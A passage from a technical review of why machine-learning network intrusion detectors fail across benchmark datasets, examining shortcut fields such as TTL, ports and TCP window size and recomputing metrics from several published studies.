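| Cross-dataset | 31.8% | 41.8% |
| Flag-everything baseline | 51.7% | 66.7% |

On their own datasets, the unsupervised models scored only about 3.5 points above the baseline, so they had little detection ability to lose. Across datasets, they scored about 25 points below it, and only 7 of their 36 scores beat it. The supervised models scored about 20 points below their own baseline across datasets. This does not show that supervised models transfer better, because the same distance from the baseline means different things when the share of attacks differs. A fair comparison would also test the supervised models on the balanced data.

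AUC avoids the problem because it does not depend on the share of attacks. *On the Cross-Dataset Generalization of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (Cantone, Marrocco and Bria, 2024) summarises a 2023 test in which Sičić and colleagues moved two unsupervised models between the four NetFlow datasets. The first was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild normal records and flags those it rebuilds badly. Its average AUC fell from 96.62% to 61.08%. The second used principal component analysis, which compresses records with weighted sums of the fields, and its average AUC fell from 95.76% to 51.56%. Guessing gives 50%, so the autoencoder kept about a quarter of its lead over guessing and the other model kept almost none. Both did worse than guessing on some pairs of datasets. Learning only from benign traffic evidently does not protect a detector when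 the benign traffic changes.

### New attacks on a familiar network

Layeghy and Portmann changed the benign traffic and the attacks at the same time, so their scores mix the effects of both. In *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti kept the source's benign traffic and changed only the attacks. Their test represents an organisation that has recorded its own normal traffic and wants to know whether its detector would catch attacks that were not in its training data.

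The study used the first NetFlow version of the four datasets, reduced to twelve fields that include duration but not TTL. For each network, it trained one random forest per attack type, then mixed the network's held-out benign flows with attacks from other networks. The table gives F1 in percent on the network's own attacks, then on the wider set. A dash means the network had no attacks of that type.

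| Source network | Botnet | Denial of service | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoT-IoT | – / 47.8 | 99.9 / 69.0 | 92.0 / 76.8 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 83.4 / 72.2 | 91.4 / 52.3 | 95.8 / 64.1 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 99.9 / 68.2 | 99.1 / 81.0 | 99.2 / 63.3 |
| ToN-IoT | – / 82.1 | 99.9 / 89.3 | 99.7 / 85.1 |

Every score with a comparison fell, by 10.6 to 39.1 points. The detectors and the benign flows stayed the same, so the false positive rate could not change, and the loss came from missed attacks. Some results were surprisingly good, such as the 82.1% that the ToN-IoT detectors reached on botnet attacks with no botnet traffic in their training data.

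The scores are optimistic in two ways. For each unfamiliar attack, Apruzzese and colleagues used some labelled examples to choose the network's random forest that recognised it best, and reported that forest's result. An organisation facing a new attack would not have those examples. They also describe including the network's own attacks in the wider test, although a table caption mentions only attacks from other networks. If the description is right, part of each score comes from familiar attacks.

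The same test was run on four datasets whose makers had used different software to produce the flow records. One was CTU-13, a collection of botnet traffic. Detectors trained on it had an F1 of 98.1% on its own botnets, 80.0% on botnets from the wider set and 38.1% on denial-of-service attacks, which were not in the training data.

Keeping the benign traffic constant does not fully isolate the effect of new attack behaviour, because attack flows also reflect the network where researchers recorded them. In another experiment, Apruzzese and colleagues trained random forests on one network's benign flows and other networks' attacks, then tested them on held-out flows from the same mixture. On the NetFlow datasets, F1 was at least 99.7% in every case. For UNSW-NB15, F1 was 99.9% on botnet attacks from other networks but 83.4% on the network's own botnet attacks. A detector can achieve the high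 scores by recognising which network a flow came from.

Apruzzese and colleagues considered this possibility and pointed out that the imported botnet traffic may be easy to recognise, since detectors also found it almost perfectly in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the dataset it came from. But a trace left by the laboratory could also make it easy to recognise in both its original dataset and the ones it was imported into. On the datasets with different flow software, they compared which fields mattered most for detecting a botnet called Rbot. Duration mattered less to the detector trained on the botnet's original network than to the detectors trained on other networks' benign traffic. They could not rule out that differences between the networks had affected the results.

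### Similar attacks on another network

Cantone and colleagues changed the network but kept many of the attack tools. They moved detectors between CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Both datasets come from the same institute, use the same software to imitate human users and have the same CICFlowMeter fields. The 2017 testbed had 14 machines, while the 2018 one was much larger and ran in Amazon's cloud. Cantone and colleagues deleted timestamps so that a detector could not learn the attack schedule, and also deleted addresses and source ports.

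Cantone and colleagues repeated the test on corrected versions of both datasets, called LycoS, because earlier work had found miscalculated fields and wrong labels. Another team had already corrected the 2017 data, and Cantone's team built the 2018 version with the same tool.

Their main metric was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between a detector's verdicts and the true labels:

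MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of attacks the detector flags, FN the number of attacks it misses, FP the number of benign flows it flags, and TN the number of benign flows it passes. MCC is 1 for a perfect detector, about 0 for guessing, and negative if the detector flags benign flows at a higher rate than attacks. In the earlier example with 1,000 flows, 90 detected attacks and 45 false alarms, it is 0.75. Flagging everything makes the formula 0/0, which counts as 0 by convention.

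Cantone and colleagues trained a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost (which builds trees one after another, like LightGBM) and linear discriminant analysis, which adds up weighted fields. The average MCC was 94.63% when the models were tested on the dataset they were trained on and 29.35% when they were tested on a different one. The 29.35% average matches the individual scores only if the one negative score, −15.32%, is counted as positive. With the minus sign, the average is 27.4%.

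The next table shows the range over the four models for each direction, in percent.

| Source → target | MCC | F1 | Flag-everything F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 → 2018 | 26.0 to 35.7 | 25.8 to 39.1 | 29.1 | 59.1 to 81.7 |
| 2018 → 2017 | 35.5 to 44.4 | 33.9 to 51.2 | 32.9 | 57.8 to 85.1 |
| 2017 → 2018, corrected | −15.3 to 10.2 | 10.2 to 17.0 | 42.5 | 53.1 to 65.5 |
| 2018 → 2017, corrected | 1.2 to 60.4 | 2.6 to 70.5 | 38.8 | 50.2 to 91.7 |

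The corrections raised the average MCC in same-dataset tests from 91% to 98%, but the cross-dataset average was lower than on the uncorrected data. Faulty fields and labels are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the loss.

Some of the cross-dataset results are better than random chance, although Cantone and colleagues describe the results as largely equivalent to it. When XGBoost was trained on the 2017 dataset and tested on the 2018 one, its F1 was 26.43%, slightly below what it would have scored by flagging every flow. Its AUC was still 80.44%, which means it gave a random attack a higher score than a random benign flow about four times out of five. Much of what it had learned was still useful, but its threshold for raising an alarm was in the wrong place.

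To check whether the different mix of attacks was responsible, they trained detectors on one type of attack at a time, with ten benign flows for every attack. The detectors often failed to transfer even when the attack was the same. For seven types, including several kinds of denial of service and password guessing, 40 of 112 combinations of model, source and target had an MCC above 50%, but none did for the other five types. Detectors of password guessing against file servers transferred very well from the uncorrected 2017 data to the 2018 data, but their MCC was below 1% in the other direction.

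The attack records are very repetitive, which helps explain these failures. One slow denial-of-service attack has 105,550 records in the corrected 2018 dataset, but only 56 are distinct, even when every field is compared. In a flooding attack from the same dataset, the average packet length is always 140.57 bytes, while the 2017 recording has three groups of values. The researchers evidently ran the tool with different settings, so a detector can learn to recognize one setting perfectly without learning much about the attack in general.

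Slowloris, which ties up a web server by keeping many connections open, was the exception, with an average loss in performance of 38.93% compared with 84.36% for the other attacks. Its records had similar distributions in both corrected datasets. The average gap between packets sent back by the server was one of the two most useful fields for detecting Slowloris in all four datasets. Timing evidently remained useful across datasets for this attack, which is slow by design.

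### Seven shared fields and no TTL

In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026) used UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT in formats close to the originals. In these formats, the datasets share only seven fields: duration, protocol, application service, and the bytes and packets in each direction. None of these is a TTL field. The researchers trained a random forest, logistic regression (which turns a weighted sum of the fields into a probability) and naive Bayes (which treats the fields as independent sources of evidence).

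The random forest classified 95.08% of the UNSW-NB15 records and 99.79% of the ToN-IoT records correctly when it was trained and tested on the same dataset. Its accuracy fell to 38.07% when it was trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on ToN-IoT, and to 39.54% in the other direction.

The same-dataset tests used all the fields in each dataset, but the cross-dataset tests used only the seven shared ones, so some of the 57-point drop from 95.08% to 38.07% may come from the missing fields. Hossain and colleagues did not report a same-dataset test with only those seven fields, which would have separated this effect from that of changing datasets.

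The paper's abstract gives the cross-dataset accuracy as "below 40%". This fits the random forest, but logistic regression reached 77.79% on ToN-IoT. The published accuracy (A), precision (P) and recall (R) are enough to work out the share of attacks in the test data:

*p* = (1 − A) / (1 − 2R + R/P)

For the random forest on ToN-IoT, this is 0.6193 / 0.7947, or 77.9%. The other two models give the same figure. The false positive rate then follows from

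*f* = *p*R(1/P − 1) / (1 − *p*)

Adding a detector that flags everything completes the comparison:

| Direction and model | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate (derived) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UNSW-NB15 → ToN-IoT** | | | | |
| Random forest | 38.07% | 38.14% | 62% | 48.98% |
| Logistic regression | 77.79% | 99.82% | 100% | 87.51% |
| Naive Bayes | 25.85% | 5.41% | 2% | 10.20% |
| Flag everything | 77.9% | 100% | 100% | 87.6% |
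| **ToN-IoT → UNSW-NB15** | | | | |
| Random forest | 39.54% | 52.67% | 84% | 52.68% |
| Logistic regression | 38.24% | 46.46% | 76% | 49.02% |
| Naive Bayes | 36.58% | 3.02% | 4% | 5.73% |
| Flag everything | 63.9% | 100% | 100% | 78.0% |

Logistic regression flagged nearly every attack in ToN-IoT, but also practically every benign flow. Its 77.79% score is therefore the share of attacks in the test data, and the model could not usefully distinguish attacks from benign traffic.

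The random forest failed differently. In both directions it flagged benign flows more often than attacks, which is worse than guessing. TTL cannot explain this, because the model had no TTL field. It did have duration, but the experiment does not separate the effect of duration from that of bytes and packets.

### High accuracy from passing everything

On a dataset of mostly benign traffic, accuracy can stay high even when a detector misses attacks. Kılıç and Şengül (2026), in *SHAP-Guided Feature Selection for Cross-Dataset Generalization in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, trained a random forest and XGBoost on CIC-IDS2017 to sort flows into one benign and seven attack classes. XGBoost's macro-F1, which weights all eight classes equally, reached up to 0.994 on that dataset. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, accuracy was still about 83%, but macro-F1 was only 0.119 for XGBoost and 0.127 for the random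 forest.

Benign flows make up about 83% of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 in this format, so a detector that labelled every flow benign would also have an accuracy of about 83%. Its F1 would be 0.907 for the benign class and 0 for each of the other seven, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.113. Both trained models scored barely above that. Kılıç and Şengül confirmed from the confusion matrices that the models labelled most attacks as benign.

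### Common findings and incompatible figures

Every team found large losses on most pairs of datasets, and none found a model that worked on all of them. The direction of transfer often mattered. Scores on the source dataset also poorly predicted which model would do best elsewhere. The random forest was the best of Hossain and colleagues' models on both sources, but its predictions were worse than chance on both targets. In Cantone and colleagues' tests, linear discriminant analysis was the weakest model when trained and tested on the same dataset, yet it had both the best and the worst single cross-dataset MCC. Kostas, Just and Lones (2024), in *Individual Packet Features are a Risk to Model Generalisation*, found that detectors that read single packets instead of flow records often fail across datasets too.

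It would be wrong to combine these losses into one average, because the studies changed different things and measured the results differently.

| Study | Benign traffic on the target | Attacks on the target | TTL in the data | Main metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layeghy and Portmann | new | new mix of types | yes | F1 |
| Apruzzese and colleagues | unchanged | mostly new | no | F1 by attack family |
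| Cantone and colleagues | new | mostly similar tools | no | MCC |
| Hossain and colleagues | new | new mix of types | not in the cross-dataset tests | accuracy |
| Kılıç and Şengül | new | mostly similar types | no | macro-F1 |

Results can differ widely even with the same training and test datasets. Layeghy and Portmann's four models had an F1 of at most 0.40% when trained on ToN-IoT and tested on UNSW-NB15. According to Cantone and colleagues, a model that Popoola and colleagues trained in 2021 scored 78.96% on the same pair, with the same NetFlow version. Hossain and colleagues' random forest reached 52.68% using seven fields from other versions of the two datasets. Random forests trained on CIC-IDS2017 and tested on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 had an F1 of 25.76% in Cantone and colleagues' test and 77.6% in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion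 Detection* (2026).

Differences in sampling, fields, model settings and F1 calculation could all contribute to such gaps. Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, found that changing only the share of attacks, from a balanced test set to the natural mix, could reverse which of two networks looked harder. In an extreme case, attacks make up 63.9% of the UNSW-NB15 records that Hossain and colleagues used and 4.0% of those that Layeghy and Portmann used. Flagging every record as an attack therefore gives an F1 of 78.0% in the first study and 7.65% in the second.

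## How much of the loss comes from time-dependent features?

The cross-dataset tests changed so much at once that it is impossible to tell from their scores what caused the loss. An ablation measures one field's effect directly by retraining the detector without that field, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the two versions on the target. Few researchers have done this for time-dependent features. Most of the evidence comes from examining trained detectors, removing several fields together, or from detectors that never had the fields.

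### SHAP values and the largest TTL

Layeghy and Portmann examined their detectors with SHAP values. For each flow record, the software compares the detector's output with and without the real value of a field, in many combinations with the other fields, and averages the differences. In their plots, a positive value means the field pushed the detector's output towards benign, and a negative value towards attack.

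The paper discusses selected pairs of tests with strongly contrasting results because there were too many plots to cover one by one. Two of the pairs concern the Extra Tree classifier, and the most important field was the largest TTL in the flow.

| Source → target | F1 | Flag-everything F1 | Effect of the largest TTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 → BoT-IoT | 94.83% | 99.82% | low values towards benign, high values towards attack |
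| BoT-IoT → UNSW-NB15 | 4.90% | 7.65% | almost all values towards benign |
| BoT-IoT → ToN-IoT | 85.50% | 78.04% | low values towards benign, high values towards attack |
| ToN-IoT → BoT-IoT | 24.42% | 99.82% | no clear pattern |

When the detector was trained on BoT-IoT and tested on ToN-IoT, every field except TTL had a SHAP value of zero, so the detector was a single threshold on TTL. Layeghy and Portmann attribute both the failures and the asymmetry to such simple rules, which work only when the target dataset has similar field values.

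The scores support only part of that explanation. The TTL threshold also produced the only result in the table that beat the flag-everything baseline. The 94.83% result is weaker evidence because BoT-IoT contains almost no benign traffic and both datasets come from the same laboratory, which may have given its machines similar TTL values.

SHAP values describe the existing detector. They cannot show how a detector trained without TTL would have scored, and that detector might have learned a better rule or another laboratory shortcut.

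It is also unclear which detectors some of the plots describe. In the text, one pair of plots shows the Extra Tree classifier on UNSW-NB15 and BoT-IoT, but in the caption the same plots show a random forest on BoT-IoT and ToN-IoT. The text and captions agree only on the two Extra Tree tests between BoT-IoT and ToN-IoT. The table above follows the text.

A neural network trained on BoT-IoT relied most on the protocol field when it classified BoT-IoT flows (mean absolute SHAP value 0.005), but on flow duration when it classified UNSW-NB15 flows (0.014). The network was the same in both cases, so the different durations in UNSW-NB15 must have changed its output. Duration may therefore have contributed to this failure, but a large SHAP value does not show whether the field pushed flows toward the wrong class.

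SHAP results also depend on how the software fills in the fields that it leaves out. It can create records that no network would produce, such as a UDP flow with TCP flags. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) adapts four explanation methods to avoid such records. In six of twelve tests, the original version of one method, LIME, chose identical top fields on every repeat, but with the adapted version the average overlap between repeats in those six tests was only 0.575. SHAP changed less. Its explanations of a neural network matched the network's behaviour with a correlation of 0.63 before the change and 0.62 after it. However, SHAP and LIME ranked the fields of one neural network in almost unrelated orders, with a correlation of −0.137. Such disagreement is less likely when a detector uses one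 field and ignores the rest, so the TTL finding is safer than a ranking of many fields.

### Removing suspect fields in three rounds

Atif and Ali removed suspect fields and measured the effect on transfer from the second NetFlow version of UNSW-NB15 to CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They drew 50,000 attack flows and 50,000 benign flows from each dataset, so a detector that flags every flow gets an F1 of 0.667. Their main detector was XGBoost with 100 trees. Before the experiment, they deleted ports and DNS query identifiers, since these describe a particular connection and not what it did.

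They trained a single-split decision tree on each of the remaining 38 fields and investigated any field with an F1 above 0.90. A field can score high because it describes the attack or because it describes the laboratory, so they sorted the high-scoring fields into three groups and removed one group after another.

The last two columns below do not appear in the paper. With equal numbers of attacks and benign flows, F1 = 2*r* / (*r* + *f* + 1), where *r* is the recall and *f* the false positive rate, so *f* can be calculated from the published F1 and recall. For the last row, the formula gives a false positive rate of 27%, which matches the rate Atif and Ali report.

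| Fields removed | Fields left | Same-dataset F1 | Cross-dataset F1 | Recall on target | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum TTL | 36 | 0.9972 | 0.0488 | 3.4% | 38% | 0.33 |
| Also four packet-length fields | 32 | 0.9972 | 0.0282 | 1.5% | 4% | 0.49 |
| Also the server's TCP flags and the largest TCP window in each direction | 29 | 0.9966 | 0.8116 | 87.1% | 27% | 0.80 |

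The same-dataset F1 barely changed, so it did not reveal any of this. On the target, the detector without TTL flagged benign flows eleven times as often as attacks, which is much worse than guessing. TTL therefore cannot have been the only obstacle to transfer.

Atif and Ali emphasise that F1 fell in the second round before it rose in the third. They hypothesise, without testing it, that packet lengths contain both traces of the laboratory and a real difference between attacks and normal traffic, so removing them also removed useful information. Balanced accuracy rose in every round, which suggests a simpler explanation. Removing the packet lengths stopped most of the false alarms but didn't help the detector find attacks, and F1 doesn't count benign flows that are correctly classified.

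The experiment cannot show how much TTL contributed, because Atif and Ali did not publish a cross-dataset score for a detector that keeps it. Four models with TTL fields scored between 7.70% and 34.89% on the same pair of datasets in Layeghy and Portmann's tests. However, Layeghy and Portmann used different models and kept the original share of attacks, so their scores are not comparable with Atif and Ali's.

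Nearly all the improvement came when Atif and Ali removed the flag and window fields, but they had already removed TTL and packet lengths by then. They tested only three of the eight possible combinations of the three field groups. Removing only the flag and window fields might have worked just as well, or it might have let the detector rely on TTL.

They also chose the final set of 29 fields by its score on the target network, which requires labelled attacks from the network the detector is supposed to be new to. The score of 0.8116 is therefore accurate for this set on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 but a poor forecast for a third network. The four repeats do not make that forecast more reliable, because they used the same 100,000 test flows and XGBoost produced the same score each time. A random forest's scores with the same fields ranged from 0.5662 to 0.7587.

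Atif and Ali never removed the duration and rate fields, which depend on measured times, so the detector that transferred best still had them. These fields therefore do not always prevent transfer, although the detector might have done better without them.

### The same 29 fields in other tests

Swapping the two datasets shows that the choice of fields alone does not guarantee good results on a new network. With the same 29 fields, XGBoost trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 had an F1 of 0.0730 on UNSW-NB15. It caught 3.9% of the attacks, and its balanced accuracy was 0.505, about the same as guessing. The random forest's F1 was between 0.0201 and 0.0378.

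Atif and Ali think the attacks explain the asymmetry. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 contains many floods and password-guessing attacks, which produce a lot of traffic, so a detector trained on it may learn to flag high volume. That rule would miss most attacks in UNSW-NB15, which are quieter, such as a single exploit on an otherwise ordinary connection. The packet counts are consistent with this explanation. The number of incoming packets fits into 16 bits in the UNSW-NB15 file but needs 32 bits in the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 file, so some flows in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 have more than 32,767 incoming packets. Recall for each type of attack would test the explanation, but Atif and Ali recorded only whether the detector correctly classified each flow as attack or benign.

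The choice of model made a difference as well. Atif and Ali fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, by adjusting under 1% of its parameters, and gave it each flow record as text, with the name and value of every field. It nearly matched XGBoost on both source datasets. From UNSW-NB15 to CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the results were:

| | XGBoost | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.8116 | 0.6582 |
| Recall | 87.07% | 87.09% |
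| False positive rate | 27.48% | 77.56% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.798 | 0.548 |

RoBERTa caught the same share of attacks but flagged 38,780 of the 50,000 benign flows. Its F1 is slightly below the 0.667 that flagging every flow would give. Atif and Ali trained RoBERTa only once for each condition, so another run might give a somewhat different result, but the gap is large enough to show that removing suspect fields can help one model much more than another.

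RoBERTa did better in their test of disguised attacks. Atif and Ali moved each attack record part of the way towards the average benign record:

*x′* = (1 − ε)*x* + ε*μ*

Here *x* is the original record, *μ* is the average benign record, and ε is the strength of the disguise. They then corrected impossible values, such as fractions of a packet. With ε = 0.2, XGBoost's F1 on UNSW-NB15 fell from 0.9966 to 0.6191, while RoBERTa's fell only from 0.9938 to 0.9675. The false positive rates stayed below 1% because the benign flows did not change. The test altered rows in a data file, and an attacker might be unable to produce real traffic with those values, but the results suggest that XGBoost still depended on narrow thresholds after all three rounds of removal.

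### A more controlled test of TTL

Beltiukov and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of TTL. Their four password-guessing detectors used it as a shortcut, which gave them an F1 of 1.0 on the campus network but failed on the cloud network.

The researchers tried to remove this shortcut by collecting new training data from a more varied mix of machines, so that TTL no longer identified the benign ones. Separately, they deleted the TTL field from the original data. The table gives the F1 on the cloud network.

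| Model | Original data | More varied machines | TTL deleted | Second redesign of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Random forest | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| TabNet (neural network for tables) | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.94 |

The average loss between the two networks was 0.40. Using more varied machines recovered 0.07 of it, or about 18%, and deleting TTL recovered 0.12, or about 30%. Individual models differed widely from these averages. Deleting TTL recovered 0.21 for TabNet but made the gradient-boosted trees worse.

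With the more varied machines, all four models switched to another shortcut, the TCP window in the first packet the attacked server sent back. The window can reflect how busy a server is, but Beltiukov and colleagues considered it only weakly related to whether a flow was an attack. For the second redesign, they made the attack program open a new connection for each password guess and increased the amount and variety of benign traffic. Scores rose to between 0.92 and 0.95.

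The researchers changed the attack traffic and the benign traffic together, so that large gain does not measure the window's effect. The 18% and 30% are cleaner estimates of TTL's effect, although collecting new data from other machines can change other fields too. Both figures come from one kind of attack and one pair of networks, and nearly all the benign machines in the source had the same TTL. TTL could matter more or less with a different source.

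### Failure without any time-dependent feature

Hakim and colleagues trained detectors for industrial networks without TTL, durations, packet gaps, rates or timestamps. They trained on Edge-IIoTset, a testbed dataset with fourteen categories of attack. They tested on Gotham 2025, which has traffic from 104 devices, and WUSTL-IIoT-2021, which comes from a testbed for industrial control systems.

The three datasets had few fields in common, so the detectors received only sixteen yes-or-no inputs. Four indicated TCP flags and four indicated the protocol. The other eight sorted the source and destination ports into four categories each: no port, below 1024, 1024 to 49151, and 49152 or above. Hakim and colleagues used broad categories so that the detectors could not memorise port numbers.

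They trained a decision tree and three small neural networks: a simple one, an LSTM, and a convolutional one, which looks for patterns among neighbouring inputs. They tested each detector on two samples from each target, one they call balanced and one with the natural mix. The last row is calculated from the share of attacks.

| F1 | Source | Gotham, "balanced" | Gotham, natural | WUSTL, "balanced" | WUSTL, natural |
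|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.972 | 0.171 | 0.180 | 0.530 | 0.134 |
| Simple neural network | 0.972 | 0.263 | 0.253 | 0.429 | 0.104 |
| Convolutional network | 0.971 | 0.194 | 0.192 | 0.424 | 0.102 |
| LSTM | 0.971 | 0.284 | 0.275 | 0.391 | 0.093 |
| Flag everything | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.14 |

The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that the samples called balanced were not balanced. Attacks made up about 10% of the Gotham sample and 37% of the WUSTL sample, compared with 10.6% and 7.3% in the natural mix. This explains why the scores on Gotham hardly changed while those on WUSTL fell to about a quarter. Recall stayed almost the same on both.

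Every detector did worse than the flag-everything baseline on WUSTL. The decision tree caught 97.6% of the attacks but also flagged about 99% of the benign traffic. The neural networks raised nearly as many false alarms and missed between a quarter and a third of the attacks. The failure was less complete on Gotham, where the LSTM caught 61% of the attacks and flagged about 31% of the benign traffic. The simple neural network came close to that, so both had learned something that carried over to the new network.

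SHAP values again helped identify a likely cause. For both the decision tree and the simple neural network, the five most influential inputs were all port categories, which together accounted for 83% and 73% of the total importance, respectively. The tree relied most on the absence of a destination port, which occurred in 40.5% of the attack traffic in the source but only 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL. Hakim and colleagues conclude that using broader categories moved the port shortcut without removing it.

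The missing ports may be an extraction fault. ICMP, the protocol behind the "ping" command, has no ports, but it made up only 11.5% of the source traffic. Judging from the published scores, about half the source records were attacks, so ICMP can account for at most about 23% of the attack records. Almost all the remaining traffic was TCP, whose packets always have ports, so a large part of the 40.5% is probably TCP records with a blank port field.

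The datasets also differ in ways unrelated to ports. Edge-IIoTset and Gotham describe single packets, while WUSTL describes flows and was produced with a different tool that left out the TCP flags. Hakim and colleagues filled in zeros for all four flags, which may explain some of the failure on WUSTL. Their experiment shows that transfer can fail badly without time-dependent features, but it cannot show how much those features hurt transfer when a detector uses them.

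### The destination port as a shortcut

A destination port often identifies the service being contacted, such as port 80 for unencrypted web traffic. In *Establishing the Contaminating Effect of Metadata Feature Inclusion*, D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2022) tested how well this field alone separates attacks from benign traffic. For each of ten intrusion datasets, they deleted everything except the destination port (or the equivalent service field) and the label, then trained a small random forest on equal numbers of attack and benign flows. Most models classified between 70% and 100% of the test flows correctly. Accuracy was 91.8% on CIC-IDS2017, 89.7% on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and 75.7% on the full version of UNSW-NB15.

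Much of this comes from how researchers simulate users. Simulated users visit a few services, while a port scan touches many ports, so the ports separate the two almost perfectly. They separate them less well when attacks and users share a service. In the older ISCX-IDS2012 dataset, web users and a denial-of-service attack both used the web ports, and accuracy was only 67.9%.

These tests each used a single dataset, but one comparison suggests how accuracy falls when the attacks change. On NSL-KDD, another older dataset, the service field alone gave 90.0% accuracy with a random split and 75.4% with the makers' own split, which adds new attacks to the test set.

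D'hooge and colleagues also tried timestamps alone, which gave about 70% accuracy on UNSW-NB15 and at least 85% on the other datasets with timestamps. The port is therefore about as strong a shortcut as the time of recording. It is also more likely to remain after data cleaning, because many researchers delete addresses and timestamps but keep the destination port to help detect attacks on particular services.

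The application service may also help explain one of the failures without TTL, the worse-than-chance results of Hossain and colleagues' random forest. It was one of the seven fields they used, and it can substitute for the destination port.

### Other explanations for the loss

Atif and Ali had deleted the ports, so ports cannot explain the failures they found. Removing ports may not help much either. When Roy and Minu removed the ports and the protocol and application fields, LightGBM's macro-F1 rose by about 4.5 points, and they concluded that these fields had made the model overfit to the testbed. However, the scores varied by more than that between runs, and the test captures came from the same network as the training captures.

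The mix of attacks has a clearer separate effect. Apruzzese and colleagues' detectors, which had no TTL fields, performed worse when only the attacks changed. Beltiukov and colleagues' detectors also performed worse when only the password-guessing program changed. UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 have few attack types in common besides denial of service, so a detector trained on one will probably perform worse on the other, whatever fields it uses.

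Labelling errors may add to the loss. Roy and Minu cite audits by Engelen and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues that found construction and labelling errors in the CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 datasets. Some labels depended on the attacker's address and the period of the attack, so an ordinary connection from the attacking machine during that period counts as an attack, and a detector that correctly classifies it as normal gets a worse score. Cantone and colleagues still found large losses after correcting both datasets, so these errors are unlikely to be the main cause.

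Differences between extraction tools can affect any field, as the blank ports and missing flags in Hakim and colleagues' data show. They cannot fully explain the loss either, because detectors still failed to transfer between the four NetFlow datasets, which all went through the same converter.

### Can any share be assigned?

The causes interact, so each one's share depends on which others are present. Suppose a detector can use either of two shortcuts, TTL or window size, and its F1 on the target is 0.2 with either or both of them and 0.8 with neither. Removing TTL first gains nothing, because the detector switches to window size. Removing window size next gains 0.6. In the reverse order, the whole 0.6 appears to come from TTL. Averaging the two orders gives 0.3 to each, but removing one field actually gains either 0 or 0.6, depending on whether the other is still present.

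This could have happened in Atif and Ali's three rounds, where nearly all the gain came in the last round. Beltiukov and colleagues directly observed such a switch when their models moved from TTL to window size. Their estimate that TTL caused 18% to 30% of the loss therefore measures the gain from fixing TTL first, while the models could still use the other shortcuts. No comparable figure exists for the four NetFlow benchmark datasets, because the SHAP analysis includes no detector retrained without TTL and Atif and Ali's ablation includes no detector that keeps TTL.

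Timestamps caused none of the loss in those tests, because the first two NetFlow versions do not contain them and Cantone and colleagues deleted them from their data. A detector that relied on timestamps would probably fail on a new network, but these experiments did not include one.

It is unclear whether durations, packet gaps and rates help or harm detection on new networks. Duration influenced a neural network that failed on UNSW-NB15, but the detector that transferred best in Atif and Ali's study kept its duration and rate fields. Packet gaps helped Cantone and colleagues' detectors recognise Slowloris. None of these teams retrained a detector without such features and tested it on another dataset.

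## Do the benchmark datasets resemble real networks?

Most cross-dataset tests train a detector on one testbed and evaluate it on another. They can reveal a rule that works only in one laboratory, but they cannot show how the detector would perform on a network with thousands of real users. Labelled traffic from such networks is scarce, so most of the evidence on how realistic the benchmarks are comes from comparing testbed recordings with unlabelled real traffic, field by field.

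### The 1999 DARPA recordings

In 1999, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) sponsored an early benchmark for intrusion detection. Lincoln Laboratory at MIT simulated a small network and its users, basing the simulation on traffic from an Air Force base, and recorded five weeks of activity. Two of the weeks contained no attacks, so that anomaly detectors could learn normal traffic patterns.

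Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, compared those two weeks with traffic to their department's main server at the Florida Institute of Technology. They counted how many different values each field took.

| Field | Values in the simulation | Values in real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| TTL | 9 | 177 |
| TCP window size | 7 | 523 |
| First four bytes of TCP options | 1 | 103 |
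| Type of service (a priority marking) | 4 | 44 |
| Client addresses | 29 | 24,924 |
| Browsers and other web clients | 5 | 807 |

Sample size does not explain most of the gap, although the real recording had about 210,000 incoming connection requests and the simulated traffic had 51,000. Half of the simulated client addresses appeared in the first 0.1% of the traffic, so a longer simulation would have added little variety. In the real recording, 53% of the client addresses appeared only in the second half.

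Many anomaly detectors raise an alarm when a field takes a value that did not appear in training. In the DARPA data, seven unrelated attacks, including a flood and several probes, had a TTL of 253 or 126, and neither value occurred in the attack-free weeks. The attack packets' TTL was one lower than that of the background traffic, which is consistent with initial values of 255 and 128 and one extra router. Mahoney and Chan believe that the laboratory generated attacks and background traffic on different physical machines, even when the packets had the same source address. On a real network with 177 TTL values, 253 and 126 would probably not be unusual.

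### A detector that reads one byte

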